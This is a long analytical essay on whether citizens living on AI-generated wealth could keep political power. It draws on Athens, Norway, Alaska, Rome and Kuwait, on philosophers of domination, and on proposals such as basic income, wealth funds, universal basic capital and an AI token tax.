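People also ignore politics for reasons other than contentment. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those offered the tools never used them, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students also got small rewards for answering quizzes about the news on those sites. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped, became more critical of the government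 and changed some of their plans.

The students had been uninterested partly because they did not know what they were missing. A few months of encouragement changed that, but a government that wanted people to remain uninformed would be unlikely to pay for the quizzes. The students also came from elite universities, and Chen and Yang measured their opinions and intentions, which do not show whether they would protest. If AI systems produced endless entertainment, people might seldom read about politics even if they remained free to do so.

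### Why lifelong provision could be different

The trials gave some people extra money while others around them kept working. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the OpenResearch payments reduced participation in the labour market by only 4.1 percentage points. Some recipients came to value work more highly. Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so even those who worked less had reason to think about their next job, and none had to imagine a life in which no employer would ever need them.

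The donors also did not want to control anyone's politics. A recipient could criticize the governor, or OpenResearch itself, without risking next month's $1,000. The trial therefore cannot show how many people would speak up against a state that could cut off their income.

Pensioners come closer to lifelong provision, but only after decades of school, work and voting. Their churches and clubs suggest that people can practise political skills without a job. It is unclear whether people who had never had a job would join such groups in the same numbers. The Cherokee children did grow up with regular payments, and the poorer ones voted more as a result. But the money was a supplement, and their country still educated children for work. If governments stopped investing in schools because they no longer needed skilled workers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, similar payments might do much less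 for the next generation.

A trial that gives cash to 1,000 people also leaves the rest of politics unchanged, including unions. Campbell notes that in parts of Europe, unions and socialist parties have brought poorer people into politics at rates close to those of the middle class. Full automation would leave most unions without members at work. People might then be as willing to take part in politics as before but no longer be asked to.

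The pensioners who wrote to Congress in 1981 were writing to politicians who needed their votes the following year. A government that was able to disregard election results could ignore such letters.

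## Populations that were provided for and kept political power

The pensioners who defended Social Security were a minority in a country of workers and taxpayers. Classical Athens, Norway and Alaska are broader cases, in which citizens in general received money or services from a public windfall and kept choosing who governed them. This lasted for most of 160 years in Athens and continues today in Norway and Alaska.

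### Athens: paying citizens to govern

In about 483 BC the Athenians found rich silver deposits near Laurion, and the state made a profit of 100 talents. Some politicians wanted to share the money out. The *Athenian Constitution*, which Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the 320s BC, says that Themistocles persuaded the people to lend a talent to each of the hundred richest citizens instead, without saying what it was for. If the people liked the result, the state would bear the cost; if not, the rich would repay the loan. Each man built a trireme, a warship with about 170 rowers, and in 480 BC the ships helped to defeat a Persian invasion at Salamis. The secrecy is hard to believe, and Herodotus, writing about a century earlier, says that Themistocles openly asked for ships to fight the nearby island of Aegina.

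The Athenians turned down a share-out of 100 talents and spent the money on a hundred triremes. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, so each of perhaps 30,000 citizens would have received 20 drachmas, roughly three weeks' wages at later fifth-century rates. The ships needed some 17,000 rowers. Many of these were citizens too poor to buy a soldier's armour, and the fleet could not operate without them.

Aristotle thought sea power gave ordinary people confidence, so that they took more and more control of the government. Even the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fifth-century pamphlet hostile to the democracy that scholars once attributed to Xenophon, grants that the poor deserved more say than the rich because they rowed the ships that made the city strong.

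Pericles, the leading politician of the mid-fifth century, introduced pay for jurors. His rival Cimon was feeding anyone from his district who came to his house, and Pericles wasn't rich enough to compete. According to Aristotle, an adviser suggested that he give the people their own money instead. A poor man who might have relied on Cimon for a meal could now earn something from the public treasury without owing Cimon anything.

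Athenian jurors received two obols a day and later three, when a labourer could earn about six (one drachma). Juries tried politicians and generals as well as thieves, so Athens was paying citizens to exercise power. It began paying them to attend the assembly only after 403 BC. The Athenians had at first refused to do so, but too few people turned up. The politician Agyrrhius introduced a payment of one obol, a rival raised it to two, and Agyrrhius then raised it to three.

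Nobody could live on the pay for attending the Athenian assembly. At three obols a meeting, and with the 40 meetings a year held in Aristotle's time, a man who attended every meeting would have earned 20 drachmas a year. The rate later at least doubled, but wages rose too. The pay replaced part of what a cobbler, for example, lost by closing his shop for the morning.

Aristotle claims that tribute and taxes supported more than 20,000 people in fifth-century Athens. Nearly everyone he lists served the city, including 6,000 jurors, 500 councillors, about 1,400 officials, and thousands of guards, soldiers and sailors. Orphans were among the few who received support without working for it. In Aristotle's own day, a man with little property who was too disabled to work could also get two obols a day after the council had examined him. Most Athenian public pay therefore depended on taking part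 in public life, whereas a universal basic income would go to people whether or not they voted.

### The festival fund and its critics

Athens also gave its citizens money for entertainment. Aristotle traces this to Cleophon, a politician of the late fifth century who gave people two obols for the theatre, and says a rival then promised them three. Many historians think Cleophon's grant was wartime relief. By the middle of the fourth century, Athens was putting budget surpluses into a festival fund and handing out money from it at public festivals. The Athenians chose most officials by lot, but they elected the men who ran this fund. These men also helped to lease out the silver mines.

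Aristotle, in *Politics*, compared handing out surplus revenue to pouring water into a leaky cask, because the poor always came back for more. He thought extreme poverty was bad for a democracy, so he wanted the state to save the money and give poor citizens enough at once to buy a small farm or start a trade. In the meantime, in his view, the rich should pay them to attend the necessary assemblies. He was wary of the assembly, though, and advised cities without spare revenue to hold few meetings.

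The orator Demosthenes made a more political complaint in 349 BC, as Philip of Macedon was expanding his power. He told the assembly that the people had once been masters of their politicians and were now their servants, content with festival money and a procession. Juvenal wrote much the same about Rome more than four centuries later, but Demosthenes was addressing people who could still vote on the matter. He wanted them to keep receiving public money, but in return for military or other service.

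Demades, a rival of Demosthenes, called the festival money the glue of the democracy. The remark survives only as a quotation, but it is plausible that poor citizens who got something from the city every year had a reason to defend its constitution. In an essay on statecraft, Plutarch says Demades also used the money to dissuade the Athenians from sending ships to support a revolt against Alexander the Great. He told them they could pay for the expedition with the 50 drachmas each that he had set aside for a coming festival, and they decided not to go.

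The story is unusually direct evidence that provision can make people passive. But it comes from a late source, and the Athenians may just have been prudent, since Alexander had destroyed Thebes for rebelling a few years earlier. In 339 BC, with Philip approaching, the assembly did give up the money, voting to spend the surplus on the war. Philip beat them the following year. Demosthenes could fairly have said that they had waited ten years too long, but the festival payments hadn't made them unable to choose.

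### Who paid for Athenian democracy, and what ended it

Slaves mined the silver at Laurion, and cities under Athenian control paid the tribute, which rose from an initial 460 talents a year to about 600 by 431 BC. Rich citizens paid for compulsory public services called liturgies. Slaves, women, resident foreigners and the people of the subject cities could not vote in Athens. From 451 BC a man needed two citizen parents to be a citizen. If his district decided he was not free-born and he lost his appeal, the state sold him as a slave.

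Many of these people were as necessary as the citizen rowers. The *Constitution of the Athenians* admits that the city needed resident foreigners for its trades and its fleet. Slaves found a way to use their importance only after a Spartan army built a fort nearby in 413 BC. More than 20,000 then ran away, by Thucydides's count. The poor citizens of Athens had leverage because they were needed and could also meet, vote and carry weapons.

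Military defeat ended the democracy three times. In 413 BC Athens lost a huge expedition to Sicily, and two years later the assembly voted itself out of power. Aristotle says most people agreed because they hoped the king of Persia would be more willing to help an oligarchy. The new constitution gave the government to at least 5,000 men who could best serve the city in person or with their money. It also stopped pay for nearly all officials until the end of the war, and the men who drafted it evidently understood that the poor could not govern unpaid.

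But thousands of the poor were away with the fleet at Samos. The crews declared their loyalty to the democracy and elected their own generals. The oligarchy in Athens collapsed after about four months, following another naval defeat. In 404 BC Sparta won the war and backed a second oligarchy, which armed exiles overthrew the next year.

The democracy then lasted until 322 BC, mostly without an empire to pay for it. That year the Macedonians destroyed much of the Athenian fleet and won on land. Their commander, Antipater, restricted political rights to men worth at least 2,000 drachmas, which excluded 12,000 citizens or more, and stationed troops in the harbour. Plutarch's *Phocion* describes the Athenians pleading with the statesman Phocion to get the troops removed. They could do little else, because Antipater did not need their rowers.

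### Norway: a fund that still needs taxpayers

Norwegians controlled their government well before they had oil money to spend. They adopted a constitution in 1814, parliament won control over the choice of ministers in 1884, and women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1913. By the time companies found the first big oil field in 1969, the state taxed incomes throughout the country and had started a national insurance scheme in 1967 that paid old-age and disability pensions. Oil revenue therefore went to a government that already had to account to its taxpayers.

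Parliament created the oil fund in 1990. The state now puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests the money abroad. Each year parliament decides how much to withdraw to cover the gap between ordinary spending and ordinary revenue. Under a 2001 guideline, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund lasts. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent starting with the 2018 budget.

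Norway's budget proposal for 2026 put spending outside the oil sector at 2,164 billion kroner and revenue outside it at 1,712 billion, leaving the fund to cover 452 billion, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. A one-off change in tax collection made that gap unusually small. After adjusting for this and for the state of the economy, the ministry estimated the underlying use of the fund at 579 billion, or 26.8 percent of spending. Taxes outside the oil sector would raise 1,560 billion, so the state still has to tax people and businesses for most of what it spends.

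Norwegians mostly receive the money as public services. They could still withhold their work, and about half of employees belong to a union. Young men and women are liable for military service. It is hard for any one party to control parliament. *Støre averted a budget ‘crisis’* (Norway's News in English, 2025) reports that two of the government's four negotiating partners did not support its budget until almost the last moment in late 2025.

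So far these parties have mostly kept to the guideline. The government asked for 608.4 billion kroner for 2027, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). Three percent would have been roughly 675 billion. The budget deal in November added only 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

The arrangement could become less secure as the fund grows. The fund's underlying share of spending rose from 21.5 percent in 2024 to 26.8 percent in the 2026 proposal. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, describes a debate over whether Norway needs another spending rule, partly because a sudden fall in the fund's value would now do more damage. Between February and April 2025, the fund shrank from over 20,000 billion kroner to just under 18,000 billion before recovering.

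Continued growth would raise a different problem, because a large enough fund could free a government from depending on its taxpayers even while everyone still had a job. At a 3 percent return, a fund of about 72,000 billion kroner would pay for all of the spending in the 2026 proposal. That is three and a half times the 20,500 billion the ministry assumed. The fund more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, and at that pace it would reach that size in about eleven years. This estimate assumes that spending stays flat, which it will not, and part of the past growth came from new oil money.

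### Alaska: a cheque that depends on the budget

Alaska pays out some of its oil money in cash. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the Permanent Fund. Politicians cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, wanted to save for future generations and keep the rest of the government from wasting the oil revenue.

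The legislature added a yearly dividend in 1980. Its first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court found this unconstitutional, and in 1982 every eligible resident got $1,000. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* sets out the formula that replaced it. The fund's managers calculate 21 percent of its net income for the last five years, and half of that goes to dividends in equal shares. For 2016 the formula gave about $1.36 billion for dividends, which implies a net income of roughly $13 billion over five years.

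These payments are too small to live on, but *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) estimates that they cut the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20 to 40 percent. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* finds that they had no effect on overall employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The state has little need to tax its residents. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, though Alaskans still pay federal taxes.

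Alaska's first payments arrived about a month before the November 1982 election. Turnout in the state rose by 8 percentage points relative to the other states, or by 18 after adjusting for population and the economy. The adjustments more than double the estimate, which is a reason to distrust its size. Alaskans were also choosing a new governor that year and deciding whether to pay for moving the state capital, which would have brought out voters anyway.

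Later changes in the size of the dividend provide better evidence, because they depend largely on how the fund's investments have done. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, found that increasing the dividend by 10 percent, or about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was strongest among young and poor people, and surveys suggested that the money made people less apathetic. In 2016 Alaskans approved a measure that registers adults to vote when they apply for the dividend, unless they opt out, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Voter Registration via the Permanent Fund Dividend Application, Ballot Measure 1*. Kuwait's government, by contrast, has been removing people from the list of citizens who can receive benefits or vote.

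The dividend itself was poorly protected. With oil revenue down and the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the legislature did not override him. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. A serving state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend law to transfer the money automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

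The court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to decide every year what the state most needed. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the income coming out. Paying the dividend therefore requires a yearly appropriation, which a governor can veto. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reported the complaint that politicians could now ignore a law requiring the payments.

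Voters still had some influence over the dividend. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full and repay the earlier cuts. The legislature would not fund most of this because it would have required deep cuts to schools, universities and health care. The dividend's main protection was therefore the same elected representatives who reduced it. Unlike the Romans whom Caesar removed from the grain list, Alaskans who lost $1,000 in 2016 could vote against the governor responsible.

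### Five conditions compared

The table compares these places with Rome and Kuwait on five conditions that might help a population keep its power while the state provides for it.

| Condition | Athens | Norway | Alaska | Rome | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political institutions older than the wealth | Partly: the assembly was older, but democracy deepened with the fleet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no: merchants won a brief council in 1938, but the assembly came after oil |
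| Recipients enacted the provision | Yes, in the assembly | Yes, through parliament | Yes, by referendum and through the legislature | Yes at first, but emperors later controlled it | Mostly no, though the assembly pressed for more |
| State still needed recipients | Yes, as rowers and soldiers | Yes, as workers, taxpayers and conscripts | As workers, but much less as taxpayers | As voters under the Republic, but rarely as soldiers | Little, except in the oil industry and during the exile of 1990 |
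| Independent organisation | Local districts and ships' crews | Unions and parties | Parties, unions and other associations | Limited: magistrates ran public meetings | Merchants, tribes and political groups, under growing pressure |
| Several centres of power | Yes, until foreign conquest | Yes | Yes, within a federal system | Until Augustus defeated his rivals | Emir and assembly, until 2024 |
| Result | Kept power until 322 BC, with two short breaks | Kept power | Kept power | Lost power to generals | Lost the assembly in 2024 |

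Old institutions were not enough to preserve Roman citizens' political power. Their assemblies had been electing magistrates for centuries before they voted for cheap grain. Athens differed from Rome mainly in who did the fighting. The crews who defended Athenian democracy in 411 BC were largely the same kind of men who sat in the assembly, whereas soldiers and urban voters in the late Roman Republic were mostly different people.

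Alaska seems to show that a state can provide for people it hardly taxes without taking away their vote, though a governor who cancelled an election there would face federal courts and, if necessary, federal troops. A small part of a large democracy can rely on other people's leverage, as pensioners do when workers support them. Kuwait also had outside protection, but its protectors cared more about the country's security than about keeping its assembly open.

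Five cases cannot establish which conditions matter. If each condition were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table covers at most five. The cases also differ in many other ways. Athens was a slave-owning city with an empire, whereas Norway is a modern state with courts, a free press and powerful allies.

Another problem is that the three successful cases were selected because their citizens kept power, so the features they share may be just as common among populations that lost it. A fair test would start with every population that came into a windfall under similar institutions and count how many were still choosing their governments fifty years later. The result would also depend on the date of the count, since Kuwait would have looked like a success in 2010.

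For decades after independence in 1968, citizens of the Pacific island of Nauru paid no income tax and lived well on phosphate that foreign workers mined. They kept electing their parliament while the money lasted and after most of it had gone. Nauru had only a few thousand voters, so its experience may not apply to larger countries. Still, it suggests that the choice of cases can greatly change the answer, and it is a reason not to conclude that people who do little of the work must lose their vote.

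### Which conditions would full automation remove?

Full automation would remove most of the state's need for its people. In Athens, the crews at Samos could defy the oligarchs because the ships needed rowers. If the ships had needed no crew, whoever controlled them could have used them without the rowers' cooperation. Norway's fund might gain enormously if it held shares in the companies that owned the machines, but the government would then depend on investment returns and company taxes. In Alaska, the state budget would change less than residents' lives, since nearly all residents now depend on wages as well as the dividend.

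People without jobs could still organise through parties, churches and neighbourhood groups, unless automated surveillance made them afraid to meet. Institutions and the laws that recipients had voted for would also still exist when the last job disappeared, but anyone who ignored those institutions and laws would have less to lose. Walker cut Alaska's dividend payment even though its formula had been law for more than three decades and the state had working courts and regular elections.

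Automation need not put all power in one place. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think it may be too fatalistic to expect democracy to fade once people's work has little value. Rich countries already support many people whose work earns little. If one rich person evades tax today, other rich people's taxes help pay for the courts that make that person comply. Owners of machines might make one another pay tax in the same way, and transfers to everybody else could continue indefinitely.

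Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a firmer guarantee than cooperation among the wealthy. The comparison with today's tax system leaves out one reason that system works, which is that most tax collectors, judges and police are ordinary citizens who expect to benefit from the taxes. Without such officials, the arrangement would depend on having several powerful owners, none of whom could defeat the rest as Augustus defeated his rivals.

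## Ways of sharing AI wealth and the control each leaves to citizens

Even if the owners of the machines kept one another honest and paid everybody else well for a century, the recipients would still depend on a decision that the owners could change. Philosophers disagree about whether this dependence matters if the money never stops. The answer affects how AI wealth should be shared, because a monthly payment and a block of shares can provide the same income but very different amounts of control.

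### What a comfortable person could lack

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk and Pettit discuss a Roman example, a slave whose master is kind and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does nearly everything he wants, but only because the master lets him. Pettit finds the same complaint in colonial America. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonists' printed paper, but declared that it could tax them again whenever it liked.

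Pettit calls this condition domination. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes his definition, in which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces him to consider the other's interests or opinions. A tax need not count as domination if taxpayers can challenge it and vote out whoever passed it. But a ruler who could halve everyone's income at will dominates them even if he never does it.

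Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent AI that wishes people well. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. In his view, the AI's kindness would not enable people to resist or replace it. They would try to please it and find it hard to plan their lives while guessing how it might react. People living on payments from a few human owners could have much the same problem.

Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. State support does not have to make people fail this test, and he favours unemployment insurance partly because it helps workers pass it. Theorists in his tradition call themselves republicans, after the Roman Republic. According to *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025), some of them favour a basic income because they worry about the power of welfare bureaucracies.

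The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried more about what dependence does to people. In *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined citizens who were equal, isolated and busy with small pleasures. An enormous government supplied their needs, managed their main concerns and kept them in permanent childhood. He thought this despotism would be milder than the Roman emperors' but would reach much further. The emperors could take a man's property or life, but they left most people's daily affairs alone.

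People might elect such a government. Tocqueville thought elections would reduce the harm but not remove it, because people who had stopped managing their own everyday affairs would soon be unable to choose anyone to govern them. The cash trials give his prediction little support, since most recipients kept voting as before. But Tocqueville was describing a government that directs people's lives, whereas an unconditional payment leaves them to make their own decisions.

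Tocqueville's description would fit better if AI systems ran the housing office, the clinic and the courts. Kulveit and colleagues expect that citizens would struggle to understand or criticise such a government's decisions, and that reviewing them might require more AI. Tocqueville's remedies included elected local officials, private associations, a free press and strong courts, all of which people could keep even if they had no jobs.

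### Could comfort be enough?

One reply is that political power matters mainly because it helps people to live well, so people who live well without it have lost little. European aristocrats lost most of their power over the past two centuries, yet their descendants can expect longer and healthier lives than they had. An ordinary voter in a large democracy has almost no chance of deciding an election, and few people seem to worry about it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as wanting to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of him all the time.

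Luck's own argument is about justified interference and depends little on comfort. He imagines people who grow decadent on AI luxury and decide to attack every civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could stop them would be better than one that could not. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop us for good reasons. He compares the AI's power to parents' power over their children. But children grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents. Luck is not confident that a real superintelligence would deserve such trust.

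*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to an AI that shared their goals could be very good and might even increase people's effective control over events.

Whether comfort is enough depends heavily on how reliable it is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that whoever controls the payments ends them for good. The payments would then have about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of lasting 50 years. If people could use votes, courts or strikes to cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to 95 percent. These risks are invented, but they show why even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to want citizens to have such powers.

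People may also disagree about disempowerment because they mean different things by it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three meanings. Domination means others hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

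Incapacitation and domination can occur separately. Bales describes a future in which humans flourish on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People there could live good lives but would have no say in most of what happened. Generous provision may likewise prevent much incapacitation without reducing domination, so comfortable people may still have lost something important.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves, so his terms must be applied carefully to systems that humans own. If a single dictator decided everything, humanity would still have influence in Bales's sense, though nearly all humans would have none. Bales also notes that very capable AI systems might have little reason to control people who were neither useful nor dangerous. A ruler who owned such systems might leave people alone for the same reason, but might also see no reason to feed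 them.

### Who could stop the payments?

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give individuals over capital, meaning the machines, data centres and company shares that produce the income. From least control to most, the proposals are charity, a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, universal basic capital, and capital that its owners can switch off.

If citizens relied on charity, any owner could stop giving. Trammell and Ho imagine owners who cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly gift to the rest of the population, which gives each a reason to keep paying. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end this arrangement, and the recipients could do little except appeal to the owners' consciences. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

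With a universal basic income, the legislature could cut or end the payment, and officials could exclude individuals. Citizens could vote, protest or sue, but they would control the machines only indirectly, by electing politicians who may tax and regulate the companies. The scheme could also fail if the companies moved abroad and left the state with too little revenue to fund it.

A universal basic income could stop being universal. *The UBI dystopia*, a forum post about abuses in Australia's welfare system, imagines a populist asking an opponent whether prisoners, people who dodge military service, or people who join unpopular protests should get the money. Each exclusion might win votes. Officials would then have to check who qualified, and recipients would have a reason to avoid officials' attention.

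A sovereign wealth fund would make the state a shareholder, able to collect dividends from a company wherever it moved and vote on how it was run. Citizens would still need the state to pass the money on, and a government could capture the fund by appointing loyal managers, buying shares in its allies' companies or spending the capital. Voters could demand published accounts and fixed rules for withdrawals, but they would have less influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes because its fund had grown so large, as Norway's might.

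Under universal basic capital, each citizen would own shares directly. To stop the income, the government would have to tax or confiscate the shares. Owners could go to court, vote at company meetings, or move abroad and still receive dividends. Trammell and Ho note, though, that a fund might give citizens more control over companies than they would have as scattered shareholders. A fund with a fifth of a company's votes can put pressure on its board, whereas millions of people with a few shares each may not bother to vote.

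People could also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and investors built up large stakes. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could then no longer raise money from their shares in an emergency, and they would depend on the state to keep the ban in place.

Companies can shrink a shareholder's stake by issuing new shares. Suppose citizens own 40 of a company's 100 shares, and the company gives another 100 to its founders. The citizens now own 40 of 200 shares, so their portion of the votes and of any dividend falls from 40 percent to 20. If the company instead sold the new shares at a fair price, the cash could support future dividends, but the citizens would lose just as much voting power. Some schemes might give citizens shares with no votes at all.

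The most extreme option would also give each owner a device to redirect, shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. People could then withhold machines as workers now withhold labour, which gives them leverage that shares alone do not. If 50 million people each owned equipment earning $12,000 a year and switched it off for a week, each would lose about $230 and the economy would lose at least $11.5 billion.

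Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches would be dangerous. A hacker or a hostile state might trigger millions of them at once, and someone with a switch for a hospital's power supply could hold its patients to ransom. A government could seize the equipment, guard it, or build replacements without switches. The switches would also need to work on police and military robots, because a government that could still use force might order people to turn the factories back on.

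Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares or family farms. People might save too little because they are used to relying on wages. Widespread ownership could protect everyone from the very rich, including people who would not have paid for that protection themselves. And the state might be able to invest, or install switches, more cheaply than millions of individuals.

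### The same $12,000 paid in three ways

A government would pay a basic income of $12,000 a year per adult out of its budget. A state fund earning a 4 percent return would need $300,000 per adult to pay the same amount, and a person living on dividends at that rate would need to own $300,000 in shares.

| What happens | Basic income | State wealth fund | Own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government suspends payments | Income falls to zero | Income falls to zero, but the fund keeps earning and a later government could resume payments | Income continues unless the government also taxes or seizes the shares |
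| The person needs money or wants to emigrate | Nothing to sell or take | Nothing to sell or take | $300,000 to sell or take, if the rules allow |
| Companies halve their dividends | Still $12,000 while the budget can afford it | $6,000, unless the fund sells assets | $6,000, unless the person sells shares |

Of the three arrangements, owning shares gives people the most protection from the government but the least from a bad year for companies. Some people might therefore reasonably prefer payments promised by the state. Combining them would be safer than relying on any one, since a single event would be less likely to stop all the payments.

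Shares also cost much more to set up. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would take about $3.1 trillion annually. Buying assets that yield this much at 4 percent would take about $78 trillion, more than two and a half times US GDP in 2024. A government could build up these holdings over decades, or require AI companies to hand over shares as they grew, though the companies' current owners would probably fight that requirement.

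Legal ownership also does not stop a government from acting against one person. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze accounts linked to protests by lorry drivers. The protesters still owned the money but could not spend it when they needed it. A federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably, but not until almost two years later.

### Would rich countries keep paying anyway?

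Trammell and Ho argue that rich countries' existing support for people whose work earns little could continue after full automation. If they are right, citizens might not need so much control. The existing support is good evidence against the view that states provide only for people whose work they need.

But states treat the elderly, the disabled and the unemployed very differently. A commenter on *The UBI dystopia* suggests that Social Security is so secure because almost everyone who lives long enough qualifies, officials don't need to keep rechecking eligibility, and pensioners make up a large part of the electorate. The same commenter calls the country's disability system very bad.

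Unemployed people in Australia have had less protection. According to *The UBI dystopia*, employees of private job agencies could stop people's payments at their discretion, and often did so by mistake. The government also ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that spread people's yearly earnings evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Under the scheme, the government could then accuse that person of hiding income and demand money back.

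Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government eventually settled a class action for about US$1.2 billion. Correcting the problem took years, even though Australians could use courts and elections. The post is a critic's summary, so it may not show how the system typically treats people. Its author searched for people who had lost payments only for holding extreme political views and found none.

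The precedent is also weaker because today's taxpayers may one day need a pension or disability benefits themselves, whereas the owner of a thousand robots would have little reason to expect to need a basic income.

Foreign aid may be a better guide to what people give when they don't expect to need help themselves and the recipients can't vote. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income, while developed countries spend 15 to 35 percent of output on support at home. Feelings for fellow citizens explain some of that gap, and those feelings could survive automation. Even a third of 1 percent might keep people comfortable if output grew enough. Trammell and Ho's precedent makes continued support more believable, but it does not show that people would keep any power over their providers.

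### Securing a claim early

Some researchers want the public to secure a share of AI wealth through government action while governments still have to please voters. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make this case for AI taxes in *Position* and recommend research on a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and companies already bill customers by the token. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

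The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so Argentina could collect it even if the company and its data centres were in the United States. It would also give Argentines more control than an American tax on the company's profits, because they cannot vote for the American politicians who would decide on that tax. But the United States has threatened tariffs over similar taxes on digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

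An AI company would have a reason to under-report its tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for a typical use of that model. As a last resort, inspectors would examine how the model had generated its output. The first two methods still have unsolved problems, and a business that ran its own copy of a freely available model could escape all three.

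A larger gap in the plan is its exemption for AI that businesses buy to produce other things. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would apparently pay no token tax on that AI. If businesses used most of the AI, the tax would miss much of the wealth it is meant to share, unless governments also taxed the finished products.

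Irwin and colleagues also overstate what happens when governments stop needing their citizens. They say most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could simply respond to such problems as they emerge. They could if the problems became obvious while voters and workers still had leverage. Waiting also has benefits, since a heavy tax now might slow useful technology to prevent something that would never have happened. As a compromise, Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that would take effect only once AI profits or economic growth passed a set level. But AI companies would be at their richest, and have the most to gain from repeal, just as the tax began to cost them serious money.

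Passing a law early is therefore not enough to secure citizens' share of AI wealth. In 2016, Alaska's governor halved a dividend that had been in law for decades. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor want the vote because it lets them defend later what they win now. An early claim on AI wealth would also need to give citizens a way to defend it, such as voting shares protected by independent courts. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of distributing control over machines, but they warn that the number of politically feasible options may begin to shrink.

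### When could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates how capable AI must be before its profits could fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, which would cost about 11 percent of national output. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks, that no new jobs appear, and that the public receives 14.5 percent of AI profits, roughly the current effective federal corporate tax rate.

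On these assumptions, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines can do. Nayebi assumes that AI in 2025 is as productive as earlier automation. If its productivity doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in about 2028. Doubling every two years would give 2031, every five years 2038, and every ten years 2052.

The arithmetic does not hold up, however. Nayebi's condition for balancing the budget is

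public share × (1 − running costs) × machines' share of national income ≥ 11 percent.

For a threshold of about five, Nayebi assumes that running costs take half of the machines' income. The public then keeps 0.145 × 0.5, or 7.25 percent, of that income. To raise 11 percent of national income this way, the machines would have to earn about 152 percent of national income, which is impossible however capable they are. Even with no running costs, they would have to earn about 76 percent.

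A larger public share solves the problem. If the public received a third of AI profits, AI would need to generate 66 percent of national income. In Nayebi's model, that requires AI to be about three times as productive as earlier automation. Nayebi presents this as a way to pay for a basic income without additional taxes, but the calculation suggests that the public would need to receive a far larger share of AI's profits than it does now. The dates are therefore a poor guide to when people could expect a payment, which would depend at least as much on politics.

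Nayebi also finds that a monopoly would make a basic income easier to fund, because it would earn larger profits for the government to tax. But a monopoly would also be in a strong position to resist the tax. Competition would leave less profit to share, although it would probably make the tax easier to collect.

### Proposals since 2025

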